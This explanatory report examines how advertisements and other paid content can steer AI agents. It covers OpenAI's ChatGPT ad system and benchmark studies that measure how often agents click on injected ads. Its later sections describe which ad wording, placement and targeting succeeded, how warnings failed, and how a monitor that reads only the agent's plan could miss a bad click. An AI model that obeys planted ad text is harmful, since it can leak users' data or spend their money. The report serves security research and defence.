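# Paid content as a route for attacks on AI agents

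## How can text that someone paid for steer an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software to take actions for a user, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. Companies now offer agents for everyday errands. For example, Google released one in July 2026 that books travel and completes forms without supervision, according to Rijo's advertising trade article *Explaining prompt injection* (2026).

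Some of the text an AI agent reads before it acts is paid content. This means anything that reaches the agent because someone paid for its placement, ranking or distribution, whether or not it is labeled. Examples include banner advertisements, sponsored search results and marketplace listings whose sellers bought a higher position. People have some practice discounting paid content, but agents take it in differently, and it can affect them in ways that have no close equivalent for human readers.

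### What an agent reads

The language model inside an agent receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The model cannot open a web page itself, so its output can include a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a browser. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as more text or as an image. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a test of web agents on copies of sites such as Amazon and Gmail, describes a loop of observations and actions. Each observation includes the user's task, the chat history, the addresses of the open pages, which tab is in focus and material from the page itself. The agent replies with a browser action, the page changes, and a new observation follows.

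The context is all the text and images the model has available when it selects its next action. Rijo lists its usual parts as the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the output of every call already made. This output, called a tool result, is the data a program or service returns when the agent calls it. Many agents also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a store of documents for passages related to the request and adds them to the context. In a long task, the user may have written only one sentence of the context, with the developer writing some more and strangers writing much of the rest.

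A single web page can contain text from several sources. In *Prismata*, a proposed defence for web agents, Villa and Tan (2026) describe a shopping page that mixes the site's own menus and purchase buttons with customer reviews and outside advertisements. On a well-built site, each advertisement sits in its own frame, and the browser stops its code from touching the rest of the page. But the advertisement's words can still enter the agent's context with everything else, and Villa and Tan point out that the context has no equivalent separation.

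Paid text remains a risk when an agent uses a site's programming interface instead of its web pages, because the same person wrote the text either way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) lists advertisers and third-party sellers among the possible attackers and treats their text as untrusted in both cases.

### Why the model has no boundary between data and orders

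Older telephone networks had this problem too. They carried the signals that controlled the switches on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could give the network commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the fix was to send the control signals down a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar fault, SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

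In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that language models make no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

Developers use special markers to show where each part of the context begins, such as the user's turn or a tool result, and train models to give these parts different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the markers work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including the user, the tool result and the model's own private reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to guess the role from the model's internal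 activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in one open model. The markers made little difference to how it scored passages written in the style of the model's reasoning. These passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's. This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This matters for paid content because an advertiser can imitate the style of a model's reasoning even though the provider controls the markers.

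Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested almost always ignored a plain command planted in text they read. But training only makes a model likely to ignore such commands, and it can still obey one whose wording nobody anticipated.

### The origin of indirect prompt injection

According to Rijo, the security company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022. The flaw drew public attention that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside showed that a line telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions could subvert a translation task. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" soon after, by analogy with SQL injection. In these early cases, the attacker typed the instructions directly into the model's input.

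Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection. It describes an agent reading instructions that someone other than the user placed in its material, and following them as if the user had given them. The researchers built mock assistants with access to search, email and an address book, and steered them with planted text. They also steered Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, with invisible text on web pages stored on their own machines. Prompts that Bing Chat's filters typically caught when a user typed them got through when they came from a page.

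Greshake and colleagues measured no success rates, and the models they used are long out of date, so the paper matters now mainly for its description of the route. That description included advertising. One demonstration tried to make the assistant produce advertisements without disclosing them, and they compared the method to search engine optimisation, which means tuning pages to rank higher in search results. They also noted that Microsoft was exploring advertisements in its chat product, and worried that users would not be able to tell which parts of an answer were advertising.

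### Commanding, deceiving and tilting

Paid content can contain instructions to an agent, mislead it about facts, or bias its choice. Planting instructions is indirect prompt injection, as Greshake and colleagues defined it. An agent that follows them either abandons the user's task or adds something the user didn't ask for.

Text can deceive an agent without giving it instructions, by supplying false information that the agent then uses to pursue the user's goal. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. In one set of experiments, they added false passages to search results and asked agents to judge whether claims were true. Passages written in the flat style of a news agency misled the agents more often than scholarly or gossipy ones, which suggests that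 deceptive text need not look like a sales pitch. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The underlying problem is harder to train away, because developers want agents to defer to outside sources to reduce invented answers, and this deference also makes agents vulnerable to false sources.

Paid text can steer an agent without giving it instructions or making false claims. An agent may choose a listing it would otherwise have passed over because that listing appears first or has a more attractive description than its rivals. Covert influence is content that shifts an agent's choice without giving an instruction and without the user knowing.

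Other researchers make roughly the same distinction between text that gives an agent instructions and text that misleads it. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI agents that do security work, separates traps that try to make the agent follow an instruction from those that fabricate evidence or bias it towards a wrong hypothesis. Google DeepMind's classification, described in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, has one class for hidden instructions and another for emotional or authoritative wording that skews an agent's reasoning. *Harness Matters* (2026) classifies advertisement placement as deceptive page design and treats prompt injection as a separate category. This is a little misleading, since an advertising slot can hold a command as easily as a misleading claim.

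The categories also overlap in practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. For example, text might falsely state that a seller requires an extra step before confirming an order. This is a claim about the world, but an agent that believes it will take the step. OpenAI observes that spotting such text becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the background information needed to do so.

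The distinction still matters because a remedy for one effect may not address another. Villa and Tan's system blocks actions that fall outside the user's task. It doesn't stop a fake review from persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product, since choosing a product is the task. They consider such reviews a problem that predates web agents and that the platform's moderators should handle.

Ordinary advertising already tries to tilt customers' choices toward a company's product through prominent placement and persuasive wording, and it can do this honestly. A customer who sees the advertisement, often with a label, can allow for its influence. When an agent does the reading, the customer may see only the agent's recommendation. An honest advertisement can therefore influence the customer covertly without anyone intending an attack.

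### What payment adds

An attacker can reach agents for free by posting a review, emailing the user or raising a page's search ranking, but must then wait for the right agent to come across the text. Attackers can instead pay an advertising network, which can show the same text on many sites they do not own, including sites the user has good reason to trust.

Advertisers can also pay to appear for particular searches, places or interests, which in effect lets them choose the task of the agent that sees their text. Villa and Tan assume that capable attackers may deduce an agent's task from web tracking, the collection of browsing data that much online advertising relies on, and write their text to match. Text about hotels is more likely to look relevant to an agent looking for a hotel.

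An agent rarely reads everything. If it opens only the first few results, whoever bought the top of the list decides part of what it considers. A paid listing also usually looks like the rest of the site, with the price and rating laid out as in any other listing, so little in the text shows that an outsider wrote it.

Paid content costs an attacker money and can leave billing records, and advertising platforms review at least some of what they carry. An attacker who needs to reach only one victim may do better with a free forum comment.

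### What the agent can touch

The damage paid text can do depends on what the agent has access to. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with a mailbox can't be hijacked this way if it never reads text from strangers, and an agent that reads the whole web has little to leak if it holds no private data. OpenAI makes a similar point using two terms from older security work. A "source" is a way for the attacker to influence the system, and a "sink" is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Paid content is a source, and the sinks are whatever the user has connected to the agent.

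If an agent has a payment card, an attacker can get it to send money without stealing any data. The security company Zscaler has found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). Tilting an agent's choice requires even less access, since the user only has to let the agent choose.

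David C's rule of thumb for the worst case is to ask what an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. Removing tools therefore limits the harm. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page of advice for users, suggests keeping its browser agent logged out during vacation research when the work doesn't require signing in. That helps with research, but an agent that makes the booking needs a way to pay.

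### A hotel in Lisbon

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. The agent can search the web and open pages, it can read and send the user's email, and it has a payment card. It thus has all three of Willison's capabilities and the means to spend money. Paid text could reach it at several points:

- The search results may begin with sponsored entries, whose titles and descriptions enter the context before the agent has opened any page.
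- A travel article on the best hotels in Lisbon may carry banner advertisements, sponsored paragraphs, or a ranking that follows the commission each hotel pays.
- On a booking site, some hotels have paid for a higher place in the list. The hotels also write their own descriptions and supply their own photographs, which matter if the agent works from images of the page.
- Some of the reviews may come from people whom a hotel, or a competitor, paid to write them.
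- If the agent queries a hotel-search service directly, the tool result may arrive in an order that reflects payment, with the hotels' own descriptions inside it.
- A search of the mailbox for an old booking or a loyalty number may turn up promotional emails from hotel chains.
- The checkout page may offer insurance or airport transfers from companies that paid to appear there.
- The company that runs the assistant may itself sell advertising and place it beside or within the conversation.

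The agent may book the sponsored listing on the booking site, at 140 euros a night, over a better hotel at 120 because the listing appears at the top and has a warm description. The user would then have a room in Lisbon within budget and no reason to suspect anything. If the listed price omits a compulsory fee that brings the true cost to 165 euros, the user will probably find out from the bill. If the description includes an instruction to copy something from the mailbox and send it elsewhere, the agent may do that and book the room as well, and the only trace might be a message in the sent folder.

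## Where does paid content reach AI assistants today?

An advertisement can appear on the same screen as an assistant's answer without the model reading it. One system writes the answer, another picks the advertisement, and the user's browser or app displays them together. If the advertisement's text stays out of the model's context, it can't give the model instructions or influence its answer, though it may still influence the user. But when an agent opens a web page that carries an advertisement, the page's text or a screenshot of it usually enters the context before the agent chooses its next action.

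Companies sell both kinds of placement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the main assistants' official policies as of May 2026. It lists advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and in Google's AI search. Advertisements also reach agents through the tools they call. *Ads for Agents* (2026) surveys servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Some of these servers return advertisements along with the data the agent asked for.

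| Where the paid content appears | Who pays | Who reviews it | Does the assistant's model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below answers in ChatGPT | Advertisers, by the view or the click | OpenAI | No, according to OpenAI, unless the user asks about the advertisement |
| Sponsored Agents in ChatGPT | Selected businesses in a US test | OpenAI | Almost certainly, but in a separate conversation |
| Google's AI search | Advertisers | Google | Unclear |
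| Web pages that an agent opens | Advertisers and marketplace sellers | The site, an advertising network or nobody | Yes, if the agent takes in that part of the page |
| Results from MCP servers that carry advertising | Advertisers, sometimes through a network | The server's operator, a network or nobody | Yes, because the result enters the context |

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. The test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that its more expensive plans would stay ad-free and that ad income would help pay for the cheaper ones. People on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

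The advertisements sit below ChatGPT's answers. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, each has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link to the advertiser's own page. OpenAI promises to label every advertisement as sponsored and keep it visually separate from the answer. It also promises "answer independence", meaning that advertising does not affect what the assistant says.

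OpenAI's system matches advertisements to conversations using what the user is discussing and seems to want, the advertisement's text, and the page it links to. If the user has left personalization on, the system can also use past chats. Advertisers can add "context hints", which describe the conversations, topics or keywords where their product might be relevant. For example, a hotel might describe people planning a weekend in Lisbon. The hints guide the matching but don't guarantee that the advertisement will appear in any particular conversation.

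OpenAI doesn't show advertisers the conversations, only totals such as the number of views and clicks. An advertiser can therefore aim text at people with a particular task in mind without learning who they are. This would be as useful to a dishonest advertiser as it is to an honest one.

The program grew quickly. OpenAI first dealt directly with a small group of advertisers, then added agencies and advertising technology companies. In May it opened a self-service tool, which *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes as open to businesses of any size. By August 11, advertising had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of that month, OpenAI reported tens of thousands of advertisers, availability in over 40 countries and revenue at a pace of $1 billion a year in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

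Some advertisers now go through more intermediaries to place ads in ChatGPT. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports, citing three people familiar with the deals, that advertisers can set budgets, place bids and upload ads through Magnite's and PubMatic's software. OpenAI's system still controls what appears. Its review therefore matters more, because a growing share of the text comes from businesses it has never dealt with directly.

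### How the auction works

OpenAI chooses among eligible advertisements with what it calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The weighting lets a more relevant advertisement beat a less relevant one that bids more. OpenAI does not give its exact formula, but the standard textbook version multiplies each bid by a relevance score.

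Suppose two hotels want the ad slot below a conversation about Lisbon. The first will pay up to $4 for a click, and the system gives its ad a relevance score of 0.9. The second will pay up to $5, but its ad scores 0.5.

- First hotel: 4 × 0.9 = 3.6
- Second hotel: 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

The first hotel wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have matched the second hotel's score, which is 2.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.78 a click. These bids are realistic, since OpenAI suggests that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

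The most relevant advertisement doesn't always win such an auction. If the second hotel raised its bid to $8, it would score 4.0 and win, despite being the poorer match. When the test began in February, OpenAI said it would first show whichever advertisement was most relevant to the chat. An auction that also counts bids is only certain to do this when the bids are close enough.

The second hotel could also win without raising its bid. If new wording lifted its relevance to 0.8, its $5 bid would score 4.0, and it would pay 3.6 ÷ 0.8, or $4.50 a click. Advertisers therefore have a financial reason to write text that scores highly for relevance, much as website owners write for search engines. The hotel might raise its score by describing its rooms more accurately, or by claiming to suit every kind of traveler.

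### Which models read the advertisements?

OpenAI explained its system in an engineering post, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, which OpenAI's *Engineering* news page dates to October 21, 2026. According to a summary of that account in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible advertisements.
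2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Other checks assess eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, apply targeting and policy rules, manage budgets, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction tool decides the placement and the price.
5. A last check can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display.

Another model writes a neutral introduction for each advertisement. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI runs the advertising system separately from the software that produces ChatGPT's answers, so an advertising failure doesn't delay a reply.

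*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a larger role for the language model, in which it runs the auctions as well as interpreting what the user wants. The two accounts are compatible if the model starts the auction and ordinary code calculates the result. Which part does the calculation matters because an advertiser might manipulate a language model into setting a lower price, which would not work on a formula.

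The model that writes the answer normally doesn't receive the advertisements. According to Search Engine Land, Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, said that the model gets no indication that advertisements are present and can't refer to them unless the user explicitly asks about one. To answer such a question, the model would need some information about the advertisement, so at least part of the advertiser's text probably enters the context when the user asks.

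If so, a user can bypass the separation, probably without realizing it. Someone who sees a hotel's advertisement and asks ChatGPT whether the hotel is any good may bring the hotel's own words into a conversation that already contains private details. An advertiser could even write the advertisement to provoke such questions. The risk is limited because the text is short and has passed OpenAI's checks, and the user has to ask. It would be more serious if the assistant could also send messages or spend money.

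In an outside analysis of ChatGPT's web traffic, AI Beat (2026) describes advertisements arriving in the user's browser in the same stream of data as the answer, interspersed with the model's words. OpenAI's servers can combine two separate outputs just before sending them, so the shared stream does not contradict OpenAI's account and is not evidence that the model read the advertisements.

The models on the advertising side are more exposed because they probably have to read what advertisers write. A hidden instruction might make the nominating model nominate an advertisement more often, or make the other model write a flattering introduction instead of a neutral one. Neither job requires access to the user's email or payment card, so a successful attack should do far less harm than one on an agent that has both.

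OpenAI also writes some of the advertising itself. Under an option introduced in October, it can change headlines, resize images, adjust the destination link and translate the text to make an advertisement more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). These edits could accidentally remove an awkwardly worded instruction. Users may also see different words from those the advertiser submitted, which would make it harder to establish later who wrote a misleading claim.

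OpenAI has the least control over the page behind the link. According to AI Beat, the images in advertisements come from OpenAI's own servers, so an advertiser can't swap one by changing a file on its website. The advertiser controls the landing page, however, and can change it after any visit from OpenAI's review software, as fraudulent advertisers have long done. If an agent rather than a person opens the link, the whole page may enter its context, and the separation inside ChatGPT no longer protects the agent.

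### Sponsored Agents

In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an advertisement can talk to a business's sponsored agent instead of going straight to the business's website. The user can explain what they need, ask questions, and follow a link to the website. The test involves selected advertisers in the United States, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026).

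Before the announcement, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described what appeared to be the same format. The agent could do the work of a salesperson by answering questions, suggesting products and collecting the details of possible customers.

A sponsored agent almost certainly reads paid text, because it could hardly represent a business without that business's material in its context. The text is meant to shape what the agent says. OpenAI handles this by labeling the sponsored conversation and keeping it separate from the one the user started. A user who knows that a hotel is paying for the agent can discount its praise of the hotel, as they would a salesperson's.

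The arrangement works less well if the user repeats the advertiser's claims in the original chat. Suppose the hotel's agent says that the rooms are quiet, and the user then tells ChatGPT the same thing. ChatGPT now has the hotel's claim in its context as the user's own statement, with nothing to show that it came from an advertiser. Models give users' words more authority than text from a web page, so ChatGPT may accept the claim more readily than it would from an ordinary advertisement.

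### Other assistants

Google sells advertising in its AI search. In January 2026, however, it said it had no current plans for advertisements in its chatbot app, Gemini, two days before OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT, as Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. Microsoft was already exploring advertisements in Bing Chat in 2023.

Meta's assistant is used in product discovery and ad targeting, but Meta had not disclosed any paid placement inside chats by May 2026, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. If a company uses conversations only to decide which ads people see elsewhere, the main concern is privacy, because no advertiser's text reaches the assistant.

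Anthropic has refused advertising in its assistant, Claude. It promises that users will not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and that Claude will not include product placements the user didn't ask for. But the promise can't cover everything Claude reads, and an assistant working as an agent can encounter many ads on other companies' sites. If a user asks Claude to find a hotel on a booking site, for example, it may read listings that hotels paid to place.

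Smaller developers can get advertisements from a network instead of building their own sales business. *Ads for Agents* identifies networks that supply ready-made code for this and examines 76 software packages that contain advertisements. The researchers let no model act on the text they collected from servers, because such text can contain instructions. An ordinary agent that calls one of these servers does not have this protection by default. A developer who installs a tool for its data may also not realize that the tool comes with advertising.

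### Can anyone check the promise of independence?

OpenAI's promise has drawn doubts since before the test started. In *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (January 2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that labels mean little to ordinary users, who can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favor a product. Checking would require access to the training data or the later stages of training, which OpenAI keeps private. The center also doubted that advertisers would accept a labeled box for long, and expected pressure to put advertising into the answers themselves.

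Sponsored Agents partly confirm that prediction. Within eight months, advertisers could pay for a conversation as well as an ad box, although OpenAI kept that conversation separate from ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI also faces financial pressure. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. A full year at the pace OpenAI reported in August would bring in only two-fifths of the $2.5 billion.

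OpenAI has already changed some of its advertising rules. In February, it kept advertisements out of conversations on sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company accepted some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. Accepting a health company as an advertiser is different from placing its advertisement in a conversation about an illness, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, still address sensitive conversations separately. The promise of answer independence has not changed. But all of these promises are company policies, which OpenAI can revise.

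OpenAI replies that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that the systems for answers and advertisements are technically separate. In March it added that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The technical separation is the stronger point because, if the October account is accurate, an advertiser can't influence an answer just by buying a placement and writing persuasive text, which would be the most direct kind of paid influence. The trust figures are weak evidence, because people who don't notice that an answer favors an advertiser have no reason to lose trust.

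The separation also does not resolve the critics' main worry. Even with separate code, a company could train its answering model in a way that happens to favor advertisers, for example by rewarding answers that keep people talking about things to buy. The model would not need to read any advertisements to develop this bias. None of the evidence here suggests that OpenAI has trained its model this way, but its description of the advertising system cannot rule it out.

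Outsiders can test part of the promise by comparing answers from accounts with and without advertisements. Differences would be hard to interpret if the free and paid plans run different models, and the comparison would miss any bias that training introduced for all users. The NYU Stern center instead wants regulators to ban paid influence over answers and to require both regular independent audits and a separation between the staff who improve advertising and those who train the model's behavior. An auditor with access to the training process could look for bias that users cannot detect.

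## Can an advertisement make a web agent act against its user?

After an agent clicks on an ad, it reads a page the advertiser wrote, and that text might lead it to give away data or buy something the user never wanted. The click alone may do no harm. In tests, agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025 often clicked on an ad if its wording made the click seem necessary. In a test from October 2026, two recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely clicked on ads and never completed the attacker's goal. Another 2026 model completed it more than a third of the time.

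### The first test with ordinary ad formats

Early evidence came from *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), in which agents clicked on fake pop-ups added to their screens 86% of the time on average. An attacker could show such a pop-up by buying an ad slot. However, in the main tests, each pop-up summarized the user's request in a few words, and an advertiser wouldn't normally know that request.

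Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AdInject*, ran the first direct test of advertising as a route of attack. The attacker had only the abilities of an ordinary advertiser, and could put text, images and a link in the ad but no program code. The attacker couldn't see the agent's inner workings, practice on it or learn the user's request. The researchers wrote a small program that inserted ads into web pages as the agent's browser loaded them, using layouts based on Google AdSense, a service that places ads on other companies' websites. They tried to mislead the agents with the ads' text and did not design misleading images.

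The agents attempted 72 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of mock websites, and 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents on a full desktop computer. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked on the ad at any point in the task. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal set by the study, so theirs is a click rate. Clicking on the ad only closed it, and the agent then continued the task.

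GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, clicked the ad in 73% of the VisualWebArena tasks when it received each page as a text outline, and in 94% when it also received a screenshot. The figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 38% with text alone and 67% with a screenshot added. On OSWorld, the general-purpose models clicked the ad in between 36% and 96% of tasks, depending on the model, the type of task and how the agent viewed the page. UI-TARS, a smaller model built for operating computer screens, clicked it in fewer than a quarter. Wang and colleagues speculate that UI-TARS is less easily diverted from the task.

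GPT-4o completed 46% of the tasks with the ad present and 45% without it, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing. This is partly because clicking the ad had no consequences. An agent that landed on an attacker's page might not have returned to its task.

### Making the click seem necessary

The most informative part of AdInject compares five differently worded ads. Both models received each page as text plus a screenshot.

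| What the ad's text did | GPT-4o clicked | Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted a brand of coffee | 0% | 0% |
| Ordered the agent to drop all earlier instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Warned of a virus | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| Guessed at what the user wanted | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Presented the click as a step the task required | 93.5% | 66.7% |

Neither model ever clicked on the coffee ad, so the agents weren't clicking on ads at random. The crude order also failed every time, probably because developers had already trained models to resist this well-known attack. The ad that worked gave the agent a false reason to think a click would help the user. Its text described the ad as an obstacle and the button as the way to remove it.

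An agent that never closed pop-ups would fail at many ordinary tasks, because real websites put cookie notices and newsletter forms in front of their content. People fall for fake close buttons too. In this experiment, the ad did disappear when the agent pressed the button. The 93.5% figure therefore shows how easily an advertiser could get a click under a false pretext, not that GPT-4o would have gone on to do something harmful.

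*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found a similar weakness in crude commands. The researchers wrote 35 attack texts by combining seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with five techniques for manipulating language models. They tried the texts on 18 everyday tasks, placing them where a website's users can write, such as in a post or the location field of a calendar event. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked. Six models, all from 2025, clicked in 25% of 3,780 runs, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

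The five techniques appeared equally often, so each would account for 20% of the successes if they all worked equally well. Commands to ignore earlier instructions accounted for only 11.6%, while texts that gave the model ready-made reasoning steps accounted for 23.8%. Social proof, the suggestion that many others have already done the same thing, has long been used by advertisers on people and was the most successful of the persuasion principles.

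An agent can also have a low click rate because it performs poorly in general. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17% of runs, but it completed only 22% of its tasks without an attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5.

### Size, position and targeting

An advertiser often has to accept the size and position a website offers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o clicked the ad in 94% of tasks when it filled about 8% of the screen and in 38% when it filled 4%. Enlarging the ad to 12% made almost no difference. When Zhang and colleagues halved the size of their pop-ups, the click rate fell only slightly, from 93% to 87% in one setting. They suspect that size matters little as long as the agent can read the text.

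Pop-ups worked best in AdInject, but agents still clicked banners in 77% of tasks. Sidebar ads reached 81%, though this figure includes pop-ups shown on pages without a sidebar. Most websites could therefore carry an effective version of the ad that doesn't cover any of the page.

Agents clicked buttons much more often than text links. TRAP tested this by attaching the same 35 texts to a button and then to a link in one email task. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links. This favors advertisers because many ad formats include a button.

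TRAP also tested the attack text in different places on a copy of LinkedIn while agents checked whether a candidate had the right to work in Europe. Three open models clicked in 4% of runs when the text was in a random post in the main feed, and in 52% when it was in the part of the candidate's profile where people state this information. A banner at the edge of a page is more like the random post, while a sponsored listing among the hotels an agent has to compare is more like the profile. Sponsored listings may therefore be the more dangerous kind of paid content, although TRAP did not test them.

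Matching the ad to the website also helped. Wang and colleagues gave a language model the host site's homepage and asked it to list ten things visitors might want to do, then work them into the ad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's click rate rose from 38% to 64% when it read pages only as text, and from 67% to 77% when it also had a screenshot. GPT-4o's click rate changed less because it was already high. In TRAP, researchers changed at most a fifth of the words to mention the user's task. The success rate rose from 3% to 19% on a calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food delivery task, though these samples were small.

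Knowing the user's request helped the attacker a lot. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the request with a guess based on the screen, the click rate for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots dropped from 93% to 54%, and it fell further in the other settings. Ordinary ad targeting falls somewhere between these two conditions. Real advertisers may be able to do better than guess from a homepage, since they can choose which searches their ads appear beside.

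The advertiser still can't choose which model reads the ad, but an ad that works on one model may also work on others. In TRAP, attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time. An attacker could write for the most resistant model and expect the same ad to work on many weaker ones.

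### Why simple warnings did little

Wang and colleagues tested three warnings in GPT-4o's instructions. A general warning about irrelevant content left the click rate at about 94%. An explicit instruction to ignore ads and not interact with them left it at 93%. A warning that named the exact button to avoid reduced the rate to 57% when the researchers put it beside the user's goal, but only to 89% when they put it in the developer's standing instructions.

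The second warning may have failed because the agent treated closing an ad as a way of ignoring it. The third warning removed this ambiguity, but the agent still clicked in more than half the tasks. A developer could write the third warning only after learning about the trick, and the attacker could then rename the button.

Labeling the pop-ups as advertisements also had a limited effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the word on a pop-up's fake button with an advertisement notice, the click rate for agents working from screenshots fell from 93% to 67%. A standing instruction to ignore pop-ups had no useful effect.

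Reading the agent's stated plan wouldn't catch every case either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an agent looking up flights wrote that it would click on the departure city field, but then clicked on the pop-up's coordinates. The written plan was sensible, so a monitor that checked only the plan would have missed the wrong click.

### What happens after the click

TRAP treats the click as decisive because an attacker who controls the next page controls everything the agent reads there. It cites a 2025 demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which text in a GitHub discussion led OpenAI's Operator agent to a website that extracted private data. The demonstration shows that a click can lead to serious harm, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

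Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the whole sequence in *ANGLER*, using REEF, a benchmark they built from nine simulated websites, including versions of Walmart, Slack and Skyscanner. The agent receives an ordinary task, while the attacker has a separate objective, such as sending a message, changing an account setting or completing a purchase. Software then checks the website's own records. The attack succeeds only if the unauthorized change is still in place when the agent stops, so adding an item to a shopping cart and then removing it does not count.

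One of REEF's five attack types uses ads. A promoted card or a corner advertisement offers something that sounds useful for the task, such as a shortcut. If the agent clicks, the next page contains more text meant to make it complete the attacker's objective. Huang and colleagues separately record an engagement rate, the share of trials in which the agent acts on the planted element, whatever happens next.

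The attacks come from ANGLER, a program that learns from its failures:

1. It first tries each type of attack on a range of tasks to collect results.
2. It then picks an earlier attack to improve. As results accumulate, it favors near misses, in which the harmful change happened but did not last.
3. A small language model rewrites the part that failed. If the agent saw the ad and didn't click, for example, the model changes the ad's wording or appearance. If the agent clicked but didn't finish, the model changes the text on the next page.
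4. ANGLER estimates each new version's chance of success, runs the most promising one and learns from the result.

For ads and other web page attacks, the estimate multiplies two probabilities:

chance of success = chance of a click × chance of finishing after a click

Suppose a flashy ad has a 60% chance of a click and, once clicked, a 10% chance of finishing, while a plainer ad has 30% and 40%. Their overall chances are 6% and 12%, so ANGLER would run the plainer one. In practice, it adds some randomness to the estimates, which lets it try versions it has little data on.

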